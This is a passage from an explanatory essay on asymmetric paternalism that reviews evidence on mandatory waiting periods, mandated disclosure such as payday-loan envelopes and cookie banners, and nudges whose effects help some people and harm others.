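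Together, the studies make it fairly likely that a wait of a few days prevents some suicides. *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults* reports that waits of two to seven days appear to work best, which is consistent with suicidal impulses fading quickly. None of these studies measured how much waiting harms deliberate buyers. The wait is probably a few days' inconvenience for a hunter or collector, but μ − μ′ could be very large for someone who wants a gun because a former partner has threatened them.

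### Food shopping

A wait may also help people who have no strong feeling that needs to fade, by giving them time to think. Brownback, Imas and Kuhn (2025), in *Behavioral Food Subsidies*, tested this with low-income American shoppers, most of whom said they wanted to eat more fruit and vegetables. The shoppers used a smartphone app to get a 30 percent discount and submit photos of their receipts. Some learned about the discount when they went shopping, while others learned about it from a short task they had to complete 4 to 48 hours before the trip.

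The discount alone raised spending on fruit and vegetables by about $5 a trip, and Brownback and colleagues estimate that the wait added another $1.46. They designed the experiment to make resisting temptation an unlikely explanation, since people buy most groceries to eat later. Their preferred explanation is that shoppers who had time to imagine the results of eating better formed a clearer idea of what they wanted.

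However, many of the shoppers who waited could also choose between a discount on fruit and vegetables and one on baked goods. Among shoppers without that choice, the wait added a statistically insignificant $1.14 (p = 0.34). In a later round of the experiment that made this comparison, shoppers assigned to wait also completed fewer trips, averaging 2.56 against 3.04. If the extra task put some of them off, it cost them discounts, even though nobody took an option away from them.

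### A few seconds before opening an app

Some waits last only seconds. People install the app one sec on their own phones to make themselves pause before opening other apps, usually social media. It shows an animation, six seconds long by default, and then asks whether they want to continue. *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec* (Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen, 2023) reports data from 280 users over six weeks. When the pause appeared, people gave up on opening the other app 36 percent of the time. By the end, they were also trying to open those apps 37 percent less often than in the first week. Together, the two effects reduced openings by 57 percent.

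The study had no control group, and people who had just installed such an app may have been about to cut down anyway. The researchers also had a stake in the result, since Riedel created the app and one sec lists Grüning as its lead scientist. But they ran an online experiment with 500 people to find out which part of the pause mattered. Offering a button to cancel had the largest effect, the delay had a smaller one, and a message encouraging people to think had none. If this holds generally, a designer could get much of the benefit from the button alone and spare deliberate users most of the wait.

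*A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse* (Haliburton, Grüning et al., 2024) examined an average of 13 weeks of records from 1,039 users of one sec, which adds a pause before chosen apps open. Over time, people tried to open those apps less often, but they continued past the pause in a larger share of attempts. The researchers take this as a sign that the remaining openings were more intentional, but people may instead have learned to tap through without thinking. App use also appeared to rise when people took a break from one sec and to fall again when they returned, so the pause had probably not changed their habits permanently.

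These users had asked for the pause, so many of them thought they were making mistakes. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025) describes a test on a broader group of 269 people aged 13 to 17, which was a randomized experiment according to *Disrupting Digital Habits Among Danish Adolescence*. Over six weeks, small pauses during social media sessions reduced use significantly, especially in school hours, and gave the teenagers more time to sleep. The teenagers did not feel that the apps had become worse or that they were missing anything. Though self-reported, this is the most direct evidence in any of these studies that a wait burdened people little.

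### Divorce

A divorce affects at least two people, who may disagree about whether it is a mistake. Since 2008, South Korea has required couples who divorce by agreement to wait, a policy some local courts had tried first. Couples with children wait three months and others one month, and a court can shorten or waive the wait in urgent cases such as domestic violence. *The Impact of a Mandatory Cooling-Off Period on Divorce* (Lee 2013) compared areas whose courts introduced waits at different times and found that the waits reduced divorce.

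China introduced a 30-day wait in January 2021 for couples who divorce by registering their agreement. Either spouse can withdraw the application during that time. Both must then return in person within another 30 days, or the application lapses. Registered divorces fell from about 3.7 million in 2020 to 2.1 million in 2021, then rose to about 2.6 million in 2023.

The fall of more than 40 percent in the first year exaggerates the effect of the wait. Some couples hurried to divorce in late 2020 to avoid it, and others went to court, where divorces rose. Marriages had also been falling for years.

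Even a reliable estimate would not show whether the wait made people better off. Some couples may have had a bad week and been glad of the chance to reconsider. In other couples, one spouse may have still wanted to leave just as much after the wait, while the other had changed their mind. The Chinese rule lets the spouse who changed their mind veto the divorce, and the other must then persuade a court to grant it. For someone with a violent partner, having to go to court could be far worse than a 30-day delay, and the Chinese rule, unlike the Korean one, has no exception for violence.

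### Abortion

Abortion is a hard case for the claim that waiting periods barely burden deliberate choosers, because the pregnancy continues during the wait. People also disagree about whose interests should count, and the asymmetric test covers only the woman's own. Someone who believes that the state should protect the fetus has a non-paternalistic reason to support a wait, while someone who believes that the decision is the woman's alone may oppose even a wait that doesn't burden her. Data can't settle this disagreement, but researchers can measure how waits affect women who have already decided.

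In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), the US Supreme Court upheld Pennsylvania's 24-hour waiting period for abortions, partly because it accepted as reasonable the idea that people make important decisions better after time to reflect. Many states later passed similar laws. Some let women receive the required counseling by telephone, mail or internet, so they need only one trip to a clinic. Others require in-person counseling and a second trip after the wait.

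Lindo and Pineda-Torres (2021), in *New Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Waiting Periods for Abortion*, studied a Tennessee law of 2015 that required two trips at least 48 hours apart. They compared the state with others that had not changed their laws. The share of abortions that took place in the second trimester rose by more than half. The evidence on the total number of abortions was less conclusive but suggested a fall. They calculated that the law raised the cost of an abortion by up to $929 for some women, counting travel, lost wages and the higher price of a later procedure. (Tennessee has since banned nearly all abortions.)

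*Cooling Off or Burdened?* (Myers 2021) compares abortion waiting-period laws across the United States that require two trips to a clinic with those that require only one. Two-trip laws increased second-trimester abortions by about 19 percent, reduced abortions overall by about 9 percent and increased births by about 1.5 percent. The effects were largest for women who lived far from a clinic, and for poor and young women. One-trip laws had little measurable effect.

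If women were changing their minds because they had time to reflect, the one-trip laws should have had a similar effect, since they impose a wait too. The difference suggests that the second journey caused most of the effect, and the length of a woman's drive is no evidence that her decision was mistaken. The two-trip laws might instead have had a larger effect because counseling in person gives women more to reflect on than a telephone call, but that doesn't easily explain why distance matters so much.

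*Utah's 72-Hour Waiting Period for Abortion* (Roberts et al., 2016) followed up 309 women who had attended a first visit. By then, 86 percent had had an abortion and 8 percent were no longer seeking one. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of that 8 percent would have reconsidered without the law. The women who had abortions waited eight days on average, rather than the required three, because they also had to find an appointment, time off work and transport. For them, the legal minimum greatly understated μ − μ′.

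### Which waits pass the test

The waiting time set by law is a poor guide to the burden it imposes. A teenager who pauses before opening an app loses a few seconds and can still do what they intended. A woman who has to make a second trip to a distant clinic may lose a day's pay and need a later procedure, or may not get there at all. Waits seem most likely to meet the test of asymmetric paternalism when the option keeps its value during the wait and the person can take it up afterwards with little effort.

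The benefit of a mandatory wait depends on whether the bias is large and short-lived, so the case for one is stronger for suicidal impulses than for confusing contracts. If the act can be reversed, a right to cancel is usually better than a wait, provided that cancelling is easy. If it can't be reversed, a regulator needs evidence about who drops out during the wait. A fall in divorces or abortions is not enough, because people may have either reconsidered or given up.

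Laws can also avoid some of the burden on deliberate choosers. Waiting for a second handgun does little to protect a person who already owns one, and Florida exempts people with a concealed weapons license from its waiting period. A law can also let the waiting period begin before the buyer visits the shop. If the pianist could register her interest by telephone on Wednesday, she could try the piano on Saturday and take it home the same day. The man who came in from the rain would not have called, so he would still have to wait until Tuesday.

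## Mandated disclosure and its hidden costs

Mandated disclosure, a legal duty to give people standard information before they decide, avoids the main drawback of a waiting period because nobody has to wait. Suppose the piano shop had to put up a sign showing how many adult beginners still play after a year. The pianist could walk past it and lose nothing, while the man who came in from the rain might learn that most people in his position give up. Disclosure therefore looks like an ideal case of asymmetric paternalism. If C is close to zero, a policy can pass the cost-benefit test even when few people are mistaken.

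Requiring the sign also avoids some objections to other policies. The regulator doesn't need to know whether the man would enjoy the piano. And since the sign corrects a false belief, even an economist reluctant to overrule people's choices has a reason to trust the choice the man makes after reading it.

Legislatures often mandate disclosure. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) found several hundred disclosure statutes in California, Michigan and Illinois alone. They conclude that mandated disclosure regularly fails and can hurt the people it is meant to help.

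### Five steps from a notice to a better choice

To benefit from a disclosure, a mistaken chooser has to notice it, read it, understand it, apply it to their own situation and act on it. The table shows how many of 1,000 mistaken choosers remain after each step, using invented rates that are not especially pessimistic.

| Step | Share who complete it | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 50% | 500 |
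| Read | 40% | 200 |
| Understand | 60% | 120 |
| Apply | 50% | 60 |
| Act | 50% | 30 |

Only 3 percent of people end up choosing differently. Even if 80 percent of those who reached each step completed it, two-thirds would drop out before the end. Improving a single step also has a limited effect. If every reader understood the notice, the share choosing differently would rise only from 3 to 5 percent.

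Ben-Shahar and Schneider collect evidence that people often don't know or understand disclosed information, and often don't act on it even when they do. In one survey, fewer than 1 percent of patients knew the rating of their hospital or surgeon. In another study, only 16 percent of women with above-average literacy correctly answered all three questions about numbers, such as what 1 percent of 1,000 is. Of the people who left investment seminars planning to change their investments, only about 15 percent did so.

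The people who complete all five steps are also probably not typical. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that disclosure gives the most help to the people who need it least, because educated people can more easily find and use the information. If those people would mostly have chosen well anyway, the benefits go to the wrong group.

### Too many disclosures

Before the buyer's five steps, a legislature has to pick the right facts, and sellers or institutions have to collect and present them properly. Ben-Shahar and Schneider give the example of the Clery Act, which requires about 6,600 American colleges to publish crime statistics. The reports give the number of crimes rather than the rate, so a large college can look more dangerous than a small one with a worse problem. Encouraging students to report crimes also makes a college look more dangerous. A woman who used to visit freshman dormitories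 on the day the reports arrived found trash cans full of them.

Their most general argument is that disclosures accumulate. They imagine a man called Chris who reads every disclosure he comes across in a day. Before he looks at the news online, he reads 3,350 words of terms from one newspaper and an 800-word privacy policy from another. Later his pharmacy gives him a 2,023-word privacy notice. At 250 words a minute, those three documents take him about 25 minutes, and he still has forms from the towing company, the bank and the airline to read.

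Each of these notices might be worth reading if it were the only one. But if a person is willing to read six notices a week and picks them more or less at random, her chance of reading the one that matters falls from one in two when she receives 12 to one in ten when she receives 60. Every unimportant notice makes people less likely to read the important one, and a legislature that considers one notice at a time will overlook this effect. Shorter forms help only up to a point, because there can still be too many of them.

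Ben-Shahar (2014) writes in *More Than You Wanted to Know* that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". Trials of particular disclosures have had more mixed results.

### Licenses that almost nobody opens

In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the license agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. Opening a license takes one click, so the obstacle was probably the effort of reading and understanding it.

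Displaying licenses more prominently does not seem to solve the problem. Marotta-Wurgler (2012), in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, found that shoppers were hardly more likely to read the more prominent licenses, and that the few who did read them were no less likely to buy when the terms were harsh.

A few careful readers can protect everybody else from bad terms, as some economists have hoped, but only if the seller would lose more from their leaving than it gains from the terms. Suppose a harsh term earns the seller $1 per customer but costs it $50 in profit whenever somebody reads the license and leaves. The seller will drop the term if more than about one customer in 50 reads the license. If only two in 1,000 do, the seller gains almost $1,000 from the term and loses $100, so it keeps the term.

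Sellers can also satisfy the customers who read contracts without changing the terms for everyone else. Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe a contract from the cable company Comcast that required customers to settle disputes by arbitration unless they opted out within 30 days. Only customers who found that sentence could use the opt-out.

### Payday loans and credit cards

Information about costs did better in a trial that Bertrand and Morse (2009) report in *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing*. They worked with a national chain of payday lenders, which make small loans that borrowers are supposed to repay from their next paycheck, though many keep renewing instead. At a fee of $15 per $100, someone who borrows $300 for two weeks and renews the loan until three months have passed pays about $270 in fees on top of the $300.

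The researchers printed short messages on the envelopes that held borrowers' cash. One version added up the fees in dollars over several pay cycles and compared them with the cost of other borrowing. Another compared annual interest rates, and a third showed how often people typically renew. According to J-PAL's summary of the trial, *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases, and Payday Borrowing in the United States*, the dollar version reduced borrowing by $55 per pay cycle, or 23 percent. The interest-rate version reduced it by $38 and the renewal version by $28. Bertrand and Morse report that the dollar version also reduced the number of new loans by 11 percent over four months.

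At $15 per $100, borrowing $55 less saves about $8 in fees per pay cycle, far more than an envelope costs to print. But the trial measured borrowing, not welfare, and a borrower who went without a loan may have paid the rent late. Credit Slips' *Disclosure 2.5* (2013), a blog post on the trial, also points out that the lenders' behavior stayed the same throughout. If the law required these envelopes everywhere, however, lenders would have a reason to redesign their loans or have staff play down the message.

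A much larger trial in Mexico was less encouraging. Seira, Elizondo and Laguna-Müggenburg (2017), in *Are Information Disclosures Effective?*, tested seven messages in a trial of 167,190 indebted cardholders at a large bank (J-PAL, *Are Information Disclosures Effective in the Credit Card Market?*). Some messages gave standard facts such as the interest rate, while others warned about common errors or compared recipients with other cardholders. The interest-rate messages had no effect on outcomes such as debt and default, and the warnings and comparisons had modest effects at best. With so many participants, the researchers would probably have detected even a fairly small effect.

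The two trials differ in too many ways to show exactly why one worked better. The payday borrowers could hardly miss the message, since it was on the envelope holding their money. It also included the completed arithmetic and pointed to a cheaper alternative, which left borrowers much less to work out in the "understand" and "apply" steps.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

Informed people lose nothing from a disclosure only if everyone else behaves as before. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this with conflicts of interest. Participants guessed the value of the coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high, and in some cases the guesser learned this.

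Disclosure led the advisers to exaggerate more. Cain and colleagues suggest that the advisers felt entitled to exaggerate once they had given a warning, and also expected the guessers to discount their advice. The guessers did not discount it enough. If a warning leads the adviser to add $4 to the recommended figure and the guesser to subtract only $2, the guess ends up $2 further off than without the warning.

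People who already knew about the conflict could also be worse off, because the advice is now less informative. C is then no longer close to zero, and B may be negative.

Results from other experiments differ on how common this is. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. A doctor who takes money from a drug company probably believes in the drug, so the patient has less reason to be suspicious. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran a similar experiment with advisers who had reputations to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

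One remedy is to show people unbiased advice alongside the biased advice. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports that people discounted the biased advice more adequately when they could make this comparison. A second opinion may therefore protect a client better than a warning, though it costs more.

### Simple grades and nervous sellers

The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* objects that Ben-Shahar and Schneider ignore many situations in which mandatory disclosure seems to work. They do accept some exceptions. Los Angeles County makes restaurants put a hygiene grade in the window, which seems to have influenced diners and led restaurants to become cleaner. A diner at the door can take in a single letter in a second and compare it with the grade at the restaurant next door.

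In *Disclosure*, Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman (2014) review the research and find support for simpler, standardized and more vivid formats, and for telling people how they compare with others. The Mexican trial suggests some caution about such comparisons. In *TMI?*, a review of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's later book, Bubb thinks the best design for disclosure has yet to be worked out.

Loewenstein and colleagues also find that disclosure often has little effect on its recipients but a large effect on those who must provide it. A restaurant owner may clean the kitchen to avoid a bad grade even if hardly any customers look at the grade in the window. Owners may even overestimate how many customers will look, in which case the food improves because of their mistake. Customers who never read the grade also benefit, so the five-step table can understate what a disclosure achieves.

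The response to disclosure isn't always good, however. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite research finding that public report cards for hospitals benefited healthier patients but left sicker ones worse off. A hospital can improve its score by treating patients better or by avoiding difficult cases. Disclosure is more likely to help when improving the product is the easiest way to improve the score.

### Cookie banners

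A cookie banner discloses a website's use of cookies, small files that can track visitors for advertising, and requests consent to store them. EU law requires consent for most cookies, and each site requests it separately, so a person who always refuses has to do so repeatedly. If she spends five seconds on each of 20 banners a week, she loses almost an hour and a half a year.

The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* summarizes a November 2025 proposal by the European Commission to let people save their consent preference once, in their browser. Websites would then have to respect it. The proposal is attractive by the asymmetric test because it would save time for people who know what they want, and people who click "accept" just to remove the box would no longer have to. The main losers would be firms that profit from careless consent, and the inequality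 counts their losses under ΔΠ.

The member states have rejected the browser signal. As Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports, their ambassadors agreed on a different position on October 21, 2026. It lists six purposes for which a site would not need consent, including measuring ads that match only the page a visitor is reading. After a refusal, a site would have to wait four months before asking again. (Anyone who opens the page for the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), which announces the agreement, gets a cookie banner.)

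Both plans would reduce the number of banners, but the browser signal saves effort by recording people's choice, while the exemptions save it by letting sites stop asking. People who don't mind being counted as visitors lose nothing from the exemptions, but those who would have refused do lose something. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, notes that the exemptions would make some tracking easier.

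Rudl reports that countries including Germany and France opposed the Commission's plan because they feared it would harm European business. The privacy group noyb blames lobbying by the tracking industry. Neither version is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the member states.

### Costs that the estimates leave out

Disclosing a contract term can protect the seller and leave customers with fewer rights, even though most of them learn nothing from it. American courts can refuse to enforce a term that is both oppressive and hidden. If the seller can show that it disclosed the term, the term no longer counts as hidden, even if nobody read it. In 2006 a federal court in Washington State rejected a challenge to a phone company's arbitration clause because the customer had unlimited time to review it.

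Notices can also mislead people who do read them. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite the disclosure of mortgage brokers' fees, which led people to overestimate the total cost of a loan. A borrower who had correctly chosen a broker's loan might then switch to a more expensive one. People who don't read a notice may still find it reassuring if they take an official-looking form as a sign that somebody has checked the product.

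Mandated disclosure burdens small firms more than large ones, because collecting the information costs about the same for both. Some American states require vocational schools to report on as many as 20 topics, and a large school can spread the cost over many more students.

The largest hidden cost of mandated disclosure may be that a legislature thinks it has solved the problem and never passes a stronger rule. This is the reverse of Whitman's slippery slope, in which a mild policy leads to a harsher one. Either could happen. A legislature can also adopt both kinds of policy at once, as the US Congress did for credit cards in 2009, when it limited certain fees and required monthly statements to show how much a customer would save by paying off the balance in three years.

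Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues studied the act in *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, using data on more than 160 million accounts. The fee limits reduced borrowing costs by 1.7 percent of balances a year, and by more than 5.5 percent for people with low credit scores. On a $2,000 balance, that is a saving of $34 a year, or more than $110 for people with low scores. They found no sign that banks made up the money by charging more interest. The disclosure raised the share of customers making the three-year payment by only about half a percentage point. If Congress had passed the disclosure instead of the fee limits, it would have given up most of the benefit.

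### When "almost free" is worth having

We can use the rates in the five-step table to estimate how much must be at stake for a notice to produce a net gain. Suppose a fifth of customers would choose wrongly, correcting a wrong choice saves $200, and a notice corrects 3 percent of wrong choices. B is then $6, and pB is $1.20 per customer. The notice costs 50 cents per customer to produce. If a fifth of all customers read it, and each spends five minutes, with time worth $20 an hour, reading adds an average cost of 33 cents per customer. The net gain is 37 cents per customer.

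The same notice loses 71 cents per customer if a corrected choice saves only $20, but if a corrected choice saves $2,000, the notice is worthwhile even when it corrects only one wrong choice in 400. If as few people read the notice as opened the software licenses, and a corrected choice saved $200, the notice would be worthwhile only if it cost less than a cent per customer to produce.

A mandated notice can do more harm than good if it displaces a stronger rule. Suppose the stronger rule would be worth $15 per customer. If adopting the notice makes that rule 3 percentage points less likely, the expected loss is 45 cents per customer, which is more than the notice's net gain.

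A low C is therefore not enough. Disclosure is most likely to help when a single, hard-to-miss fact could change an expensive decision, as with the message on the payday borrowers' envelopes, or when sellers will improve the product to avoid disclosing a bad number. It helps much less when people already know the facts, as most smokers do.

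## Nudges that help some people and harm others

Researchers usually judge a nudge by its average effect, such as how much a label reduces sales of sugary drinks or a letter reduces energy use. Asymmetric paternalism also requires knowing who responded, because the label may have reduced purchases by people who were already buying the right amount. *When Do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?* (Allcott, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) works out when a nudge does more good than harm if people respond to it differently.

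### Why the average can mislead

Suppose half the buyers of a sugary drink are inattentive to their health and overvalue each bottle by $2. The other half are careful and value it correctly. The government requires a warning label. The inattentive buyers ignore it. The careful buyers overreact to it and now undervalue each bottle by $1.

| | Without the label | With the label |
|---|---|---|
| Inattentive buyers' distortion | 2 | 2 |
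| Careful buyers' distortion | 0 | −1 |
| Average distortion | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average squared distortion | 2 | 2.5 |

The label reduces sales and brings buyers' average valuation of the drink closer to the correct one, but it helps nobody and makes half the buyers choose worse.

The last row of the table measures the harm because losses grow with the square of the distortion, as with the small tax on chips. Doubling a bias doubles both the number of mistaken purchases and the average loss on each.

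In the model that Allcott and colleagues use, a person buys a product if

v + γ + στ > p.

Here v is what the product is worth to the person, p is its price, and γ is the person's bias. τ is the nudge's effect on what the person would pay, and σ is the nudge's strength, from 0 (no nudge) to 1 (full strength). A tax raises the price by the same amount for everyone, whereas τ can differ across people and can be large even for those with no bias (γ = 0).

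The average squared distortion equals the square of the average distortion plus the distortion variance, which measures how much the errors in people's choices differ from one person to another. Without the label, both parts are 1. With it, the square of the average falls to 0.25, but the variance rises to 2.25. At full strength, a nudge changes the variance by

2Cov(γ, τ) + Var(τ).

The covariance is negative if the nudge reduces demand most among the people who overvalue the product most. Var(τ) can't be negative, so a nudge with uneven effects increases the variance unless the covariance is negative enough to offset Var(τ). In the example, the covariance is 0.5 and Var(τ) is 0.25, so the variance increases by 2(0.5) + 0.25 = 1.25.

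A nudge can also do good without changing total sales. Suppose two-thirds of buyers overvalue a product by $2 and one-third undervalue it by $2. Better information lowers what each overvaluer would pay by $1 and raises what each undervaluer would pay by $2. The average effect is zero, so a researcher looking only at sales might conclude that the information did nothing, but the average squared distortion falls from 4 to about 0.67.

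Information that is right on average can still do harm if it is wrong for many individuals. The official American fuel-cost label, for example, is calculated for someone who drives 15,000 miles a year, so it exaggerates the savings from an efficient car for people who drive less and understates them for people who drive more.

### When a tax has already corrected the average

The case for the label gets worse if the government also taxes the drink, because the label's one benefit was to reduce the average distortion, and the tax already does that. Without the label, the best tax is $1 a bottle, which equals the average distortion. Inattentive buyers still buy too much and careful ones now buy too little, but the average distortion is zero and only the variance of 1 remains. With the label, the best tax is 50 cents, and the remaining variance is 2.25. The label therefore adds 1.25 to the average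 squared distortion when there is a tax, compared with 0.5 when there is none.

A nudge can also lower efficiency even if it corrects some people's mistakes and affects nobody else's choices. Suppose that everyone overvalues the drink by $2. A tax of $2 then leads everyone to choose correctly. Now suppose a nudge fully corrects the mistake for half of them. That half still pays the tax, so they buy too little. The government's best response is to cut the tax to $1, which leaves the corrected half with a distortion of −1 and the other half with a distortion of 1. The average squared distortion rises from 0 to 1. Without any tax, the same nudge would have reduced it from 4 to 2.

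Few governments set taxes this precisely. Where a tax is missing or much too low, a nudge's average effect still matters, and curing half the population is clearly worthwhile.

Fixed supply has the same effect as an optimal tax. Suppose that a lake has 100 cottages to rent and that everyone overvalues a week there by $200. The rent is $200 too high, but the cottages still go to the 100 families who will enjoy them most. If a leaflet about mosquitoes corrects half the families, some of the corrected families will lose their cottages to uncorrected families who will enjoy the lake less. Renters as a group may still gain because the rent falls, but the owners lose more than the renters gain.

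In most markets supply adjusts only partly, so nudges change prices somewhat. If sellers pass on 80 percent of a tax to buyers, a label that reduces what people would pay by 50 cents on average lowers the price by 10 cents. The lower price benefits deliberate choosers too. A nudge that increases demand makes them pay more, even if they never notice the nudge. As Allcott and colleagues point out, the price change is not negligible compared with the nudge's other effects, and the amount it transfers between buyers and sellers can exceed the gain in efficiency.

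All these results concern total surplus, which, like the 2003 inequality, counts sellers' profits in full. A bias can raise total surplus. If a monopolist charges $2 more than a drink costs to make, people who overvalue the drink by $2 buy the efficient amount, and correcting their bias reduces total surplus.

### Fuel labels and soda warnings

Allcott and colleagues ran two online experiments to measure how much these effects matter. In one, 1,267 American car owners imagined leasing one of two similar new sedans for three years, one that gets 23 miles per gallon and one that gets 30. They first reported how much they drove, what they paid for gas, and what they would pay for each car if gas were free. The researchers subtracted the cost of gas from that last answer to calculate what each car was worth to the participant, and measured bias as the gap between that value and what the participant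 later offered to pay. Participants earned more money if their choices matched those values. They made one set of choices without labels and another with one of four fuel labels, except for a control group that saw no label either time.

In the other experiment, 2,619 people chose between their favorite sugary drinks and sugar-free alternatives. They then chose again with a nutrition label, a stop-sign warning, a graphic warning or no label. About a fifth received a drink they had chosen. Researchers can't calculate what a soda is worth to somebody the way they can with fuel, so they estimated bias from a nutrition quiz and from how strongly people agreed that they drank sugary drinks more often than they should.

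The table combines the results for all labels in each experiment. "Harm to others" means climate damage for the cars and shared health costs for the drinks.

| | Cars, per year of leasing | Drinks, per 12-pack |
|---|---|---|
| Average bias toward the worse option | $135 | $2.56 |
| Average harm to others | $50 | $1.22 |
| Average effect of labels on what people would pay | −$59 | −$0.43 |
| Standard deviation of that effect | $174 | $0.86 |
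| Change in total surplus without a tax | −$0.07 | +$0.11 |
| Change in total surplus with the best tax | −$4.43 | −$0.07 |

The labels reduced demand for the less efficient car and for sugary drinks on average, as intended, but their effects varied widely from person to person. If the effects follow a bell curve, as the researchers assume, the fuel labels made more than a third of people value the less efficient car more, and the drink labels made about three in ten value the sugary drink more.

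The fuel labels' effects had no detectable relation to people's biases. The drink labels had somewhat larger effects on people who were less biased, the opposite of what asymmetric paternalism requires. The effect of graphic warnings on people who said they "definitely" drank too much was only about a third of the effect on everyone else. Yet graphic warnings had the largest average effect of the three drink labels, so anyone comparing only average effects would have judged them the best. Participants said they would pay about $1 on average to keep graphic warnings off a 12-pack, but about $2 to have the nutrition label on it. The surplus figures leave out these preferences, which would count heavily against the graphic warnings.

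For cars, the loss without a tax is tiny because two much larger effects nearly cancel. The labels would have increased surplus by $4.36 a year if they had affected everyone equally, but the extra variance in distortions reduced it by $4.43. With the best possible tax, only the $4.43 loss remains.

The car estimates are too imprecise to show whether the labels did good or harm. Changing the estimated covariance between bias and label effects by one standard error would change total surplus by about $13. The corresponding figure for drinks is less than a cent, but the drink estimates depend heavily on whether a quiz and one question about self-control can measure bias. Both analyses also rely on the assumption that errors in measuring bias are unrelated to how people respond to labels.

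Allcott and colleagues don't expect their exact numbers to hold elsewhere. Their participants chose between two options on a screen, with a prominent label and none of the distractions of a shop. Some may have responded to the labels because they thought the researchers wanted them to. The researchers still expect the variation in effects to matter in other settings, though they can't yet say which kinds of nudge increase distortion variance. They suspect that warnings increase it when they leave out how large a danger is, because people then have to guess.

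### Asking people what a nudge is worth to them

Another approach is to ask people how much they would pay to receive or avoid a nudge, which doesn't require measuring bias. Allcott and Kessler (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*, used it to study home energy reports, letters that compare a household's energy use with its neighbors' and suggest ways to save energy. A gas utility in New York State sent up to four reports over one winter to about 10,000 randomly chosen households. It then asked them to choose between checks of various sizes, with or without more reports. For example, a household that prefers four more reports and a $9 check to a $10 check alone values the reports at $1 or more.

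According to *The Welfare Effects of Behavioral Energy Conservation in the United States*, J-PAL's summary of the study, households would pay an average of about $2.80 for a second year of the energy reports. One in five would pay at least $9, but 34 percent preferred not to get them even for free. Reminding people that the reports compared them with their neighbors reduced what they would pay by 69 cents. Heavy energy users were more likely to say the reports made them feel guilty or pressured.

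Utilities usually evaluate such programs by comparing the value of the energy saved with the cost of the reports. This leaves out what households give up to save energy, such as a warm living room or the money they spend on insulation. Allcott and Kessler put these costs at about $2.10 per household. The reports still increased welfare by 77 cents per household, but the usual method would have overstated the gain almost fourfold. They estimate that the overstatement could total $620 million across all such programs.

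In their 2016 working paper, Allcott and Kessler calculated that the utility's customers already paid about 2 percent more for gas than it cost society, including the damage from pollution. Because the price was already about right, reducing gas use brought almost no net benefit to anyone else, as in the optimal-tax result, and any gain had to come from the recipients themselves.

Allcott and Kessler estimate that, because households valued the reports so differently, the welfare gains would double if the reports went only to the households an algorithm predicts will benefit most. Letting people sign up would be simpler, but only 1.5 percent did when a utility in Ohio offered free reports to 250,000 customers.

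The method relies on people knowing what a nudge does for them. That is plausible for someone who has just had a winter of energy reports, but much less so for a man who wrongly believes he has perfect self-control, since he would pay nothing for a reminder he badly needs. The method also can't value a nudge that people never notice, such as the order of food in a cafeteria. And only about a quarter of the households answered the survey. In the 2016 version, the program would have reduced welfare by $1.73 per household if the reports were worth nothing to everyone who didn't answer, though Allcott and Kessler consider that assumption unrealistic.

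### Pride, guilt and annoyance

The feelings a nudge causes are part of its effect on welfare, as in Glaeser's example of a guilt campaign. *Measuring the Welfare Effects of Shame and Pride* (Butera, Metcalfe and colleagues, 2022) put a money value on public recognition in experiments on exercise and charity. Recognition motivated people in every experiment, but it made high performers much better off and low performers much worse off. *Replication Report* reproduced the results of one of the experiments, which tested recognition for effort on a task.

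If a gym publishes its members' attendance, the member who comes every day feels proud, and the one who came twice feels ashamed. The gym probably hoped to help the second member. Her shame may be worth it if it gets her to exercise, but a study of average attendance would not count it. Researchers can count it by valuing pride and shame in money, but that doesn't show whether people were exercising too little before the list was published.

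Calorie labels on menus, which became compulsory in American chain restaurants in 2018, also seem to help some people and harm others. Thunström (2019), in *Welfare effects of nudges*, asked people to choose a hypothetical restaurant meal with or without calorie information. The labels increased welfare on average but made people with little self-control around food feel worse. *Incidence of an Emotional Tax*, an earlier version of the study, also reports that these people changed their orders less than people with more self-control, and so benefited less from the labels.

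Thunström's experiment measured only short-term effects, and nobody ate the meals. Someone who hates the label today may still be healthier in ten years because of it, unless they learn not to look. The bad feeling may also pass quickly. In *Facing it*, a small laboratory study, researchers offered people popcorn and used software to read their facial expressions. While people were choosing, calorie information affected their emotions in ways that depended on how health-conscious they were. It did not affect their emotions while they watched film clips afterwards.

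Reminders can also annoy people. *The Hidden Costs of Nudging* (Damgaard and Gravert 2018) found that reminders from a charity increased donations but also led more people to unsubscribe from its mailing list. Thunström notes in an overview of this research that accounting for the psychological burden of the reminders substantially changed their estimated effect on welfare. Unsubscribing is good evidence of annoyance because people do it without a researcher asking. But it misses annoyed people who delete the message instead, so Damgaard and Gravert need a model of donors' behavior to estimate the reminders' total burden from the unsubscription data.

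### When better choices raise other people's premiums

*Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets* (Handel 2013) describes a case in which helping people choose better makes the group as a whole worse off, because the cost of insurance depends on who buys it.

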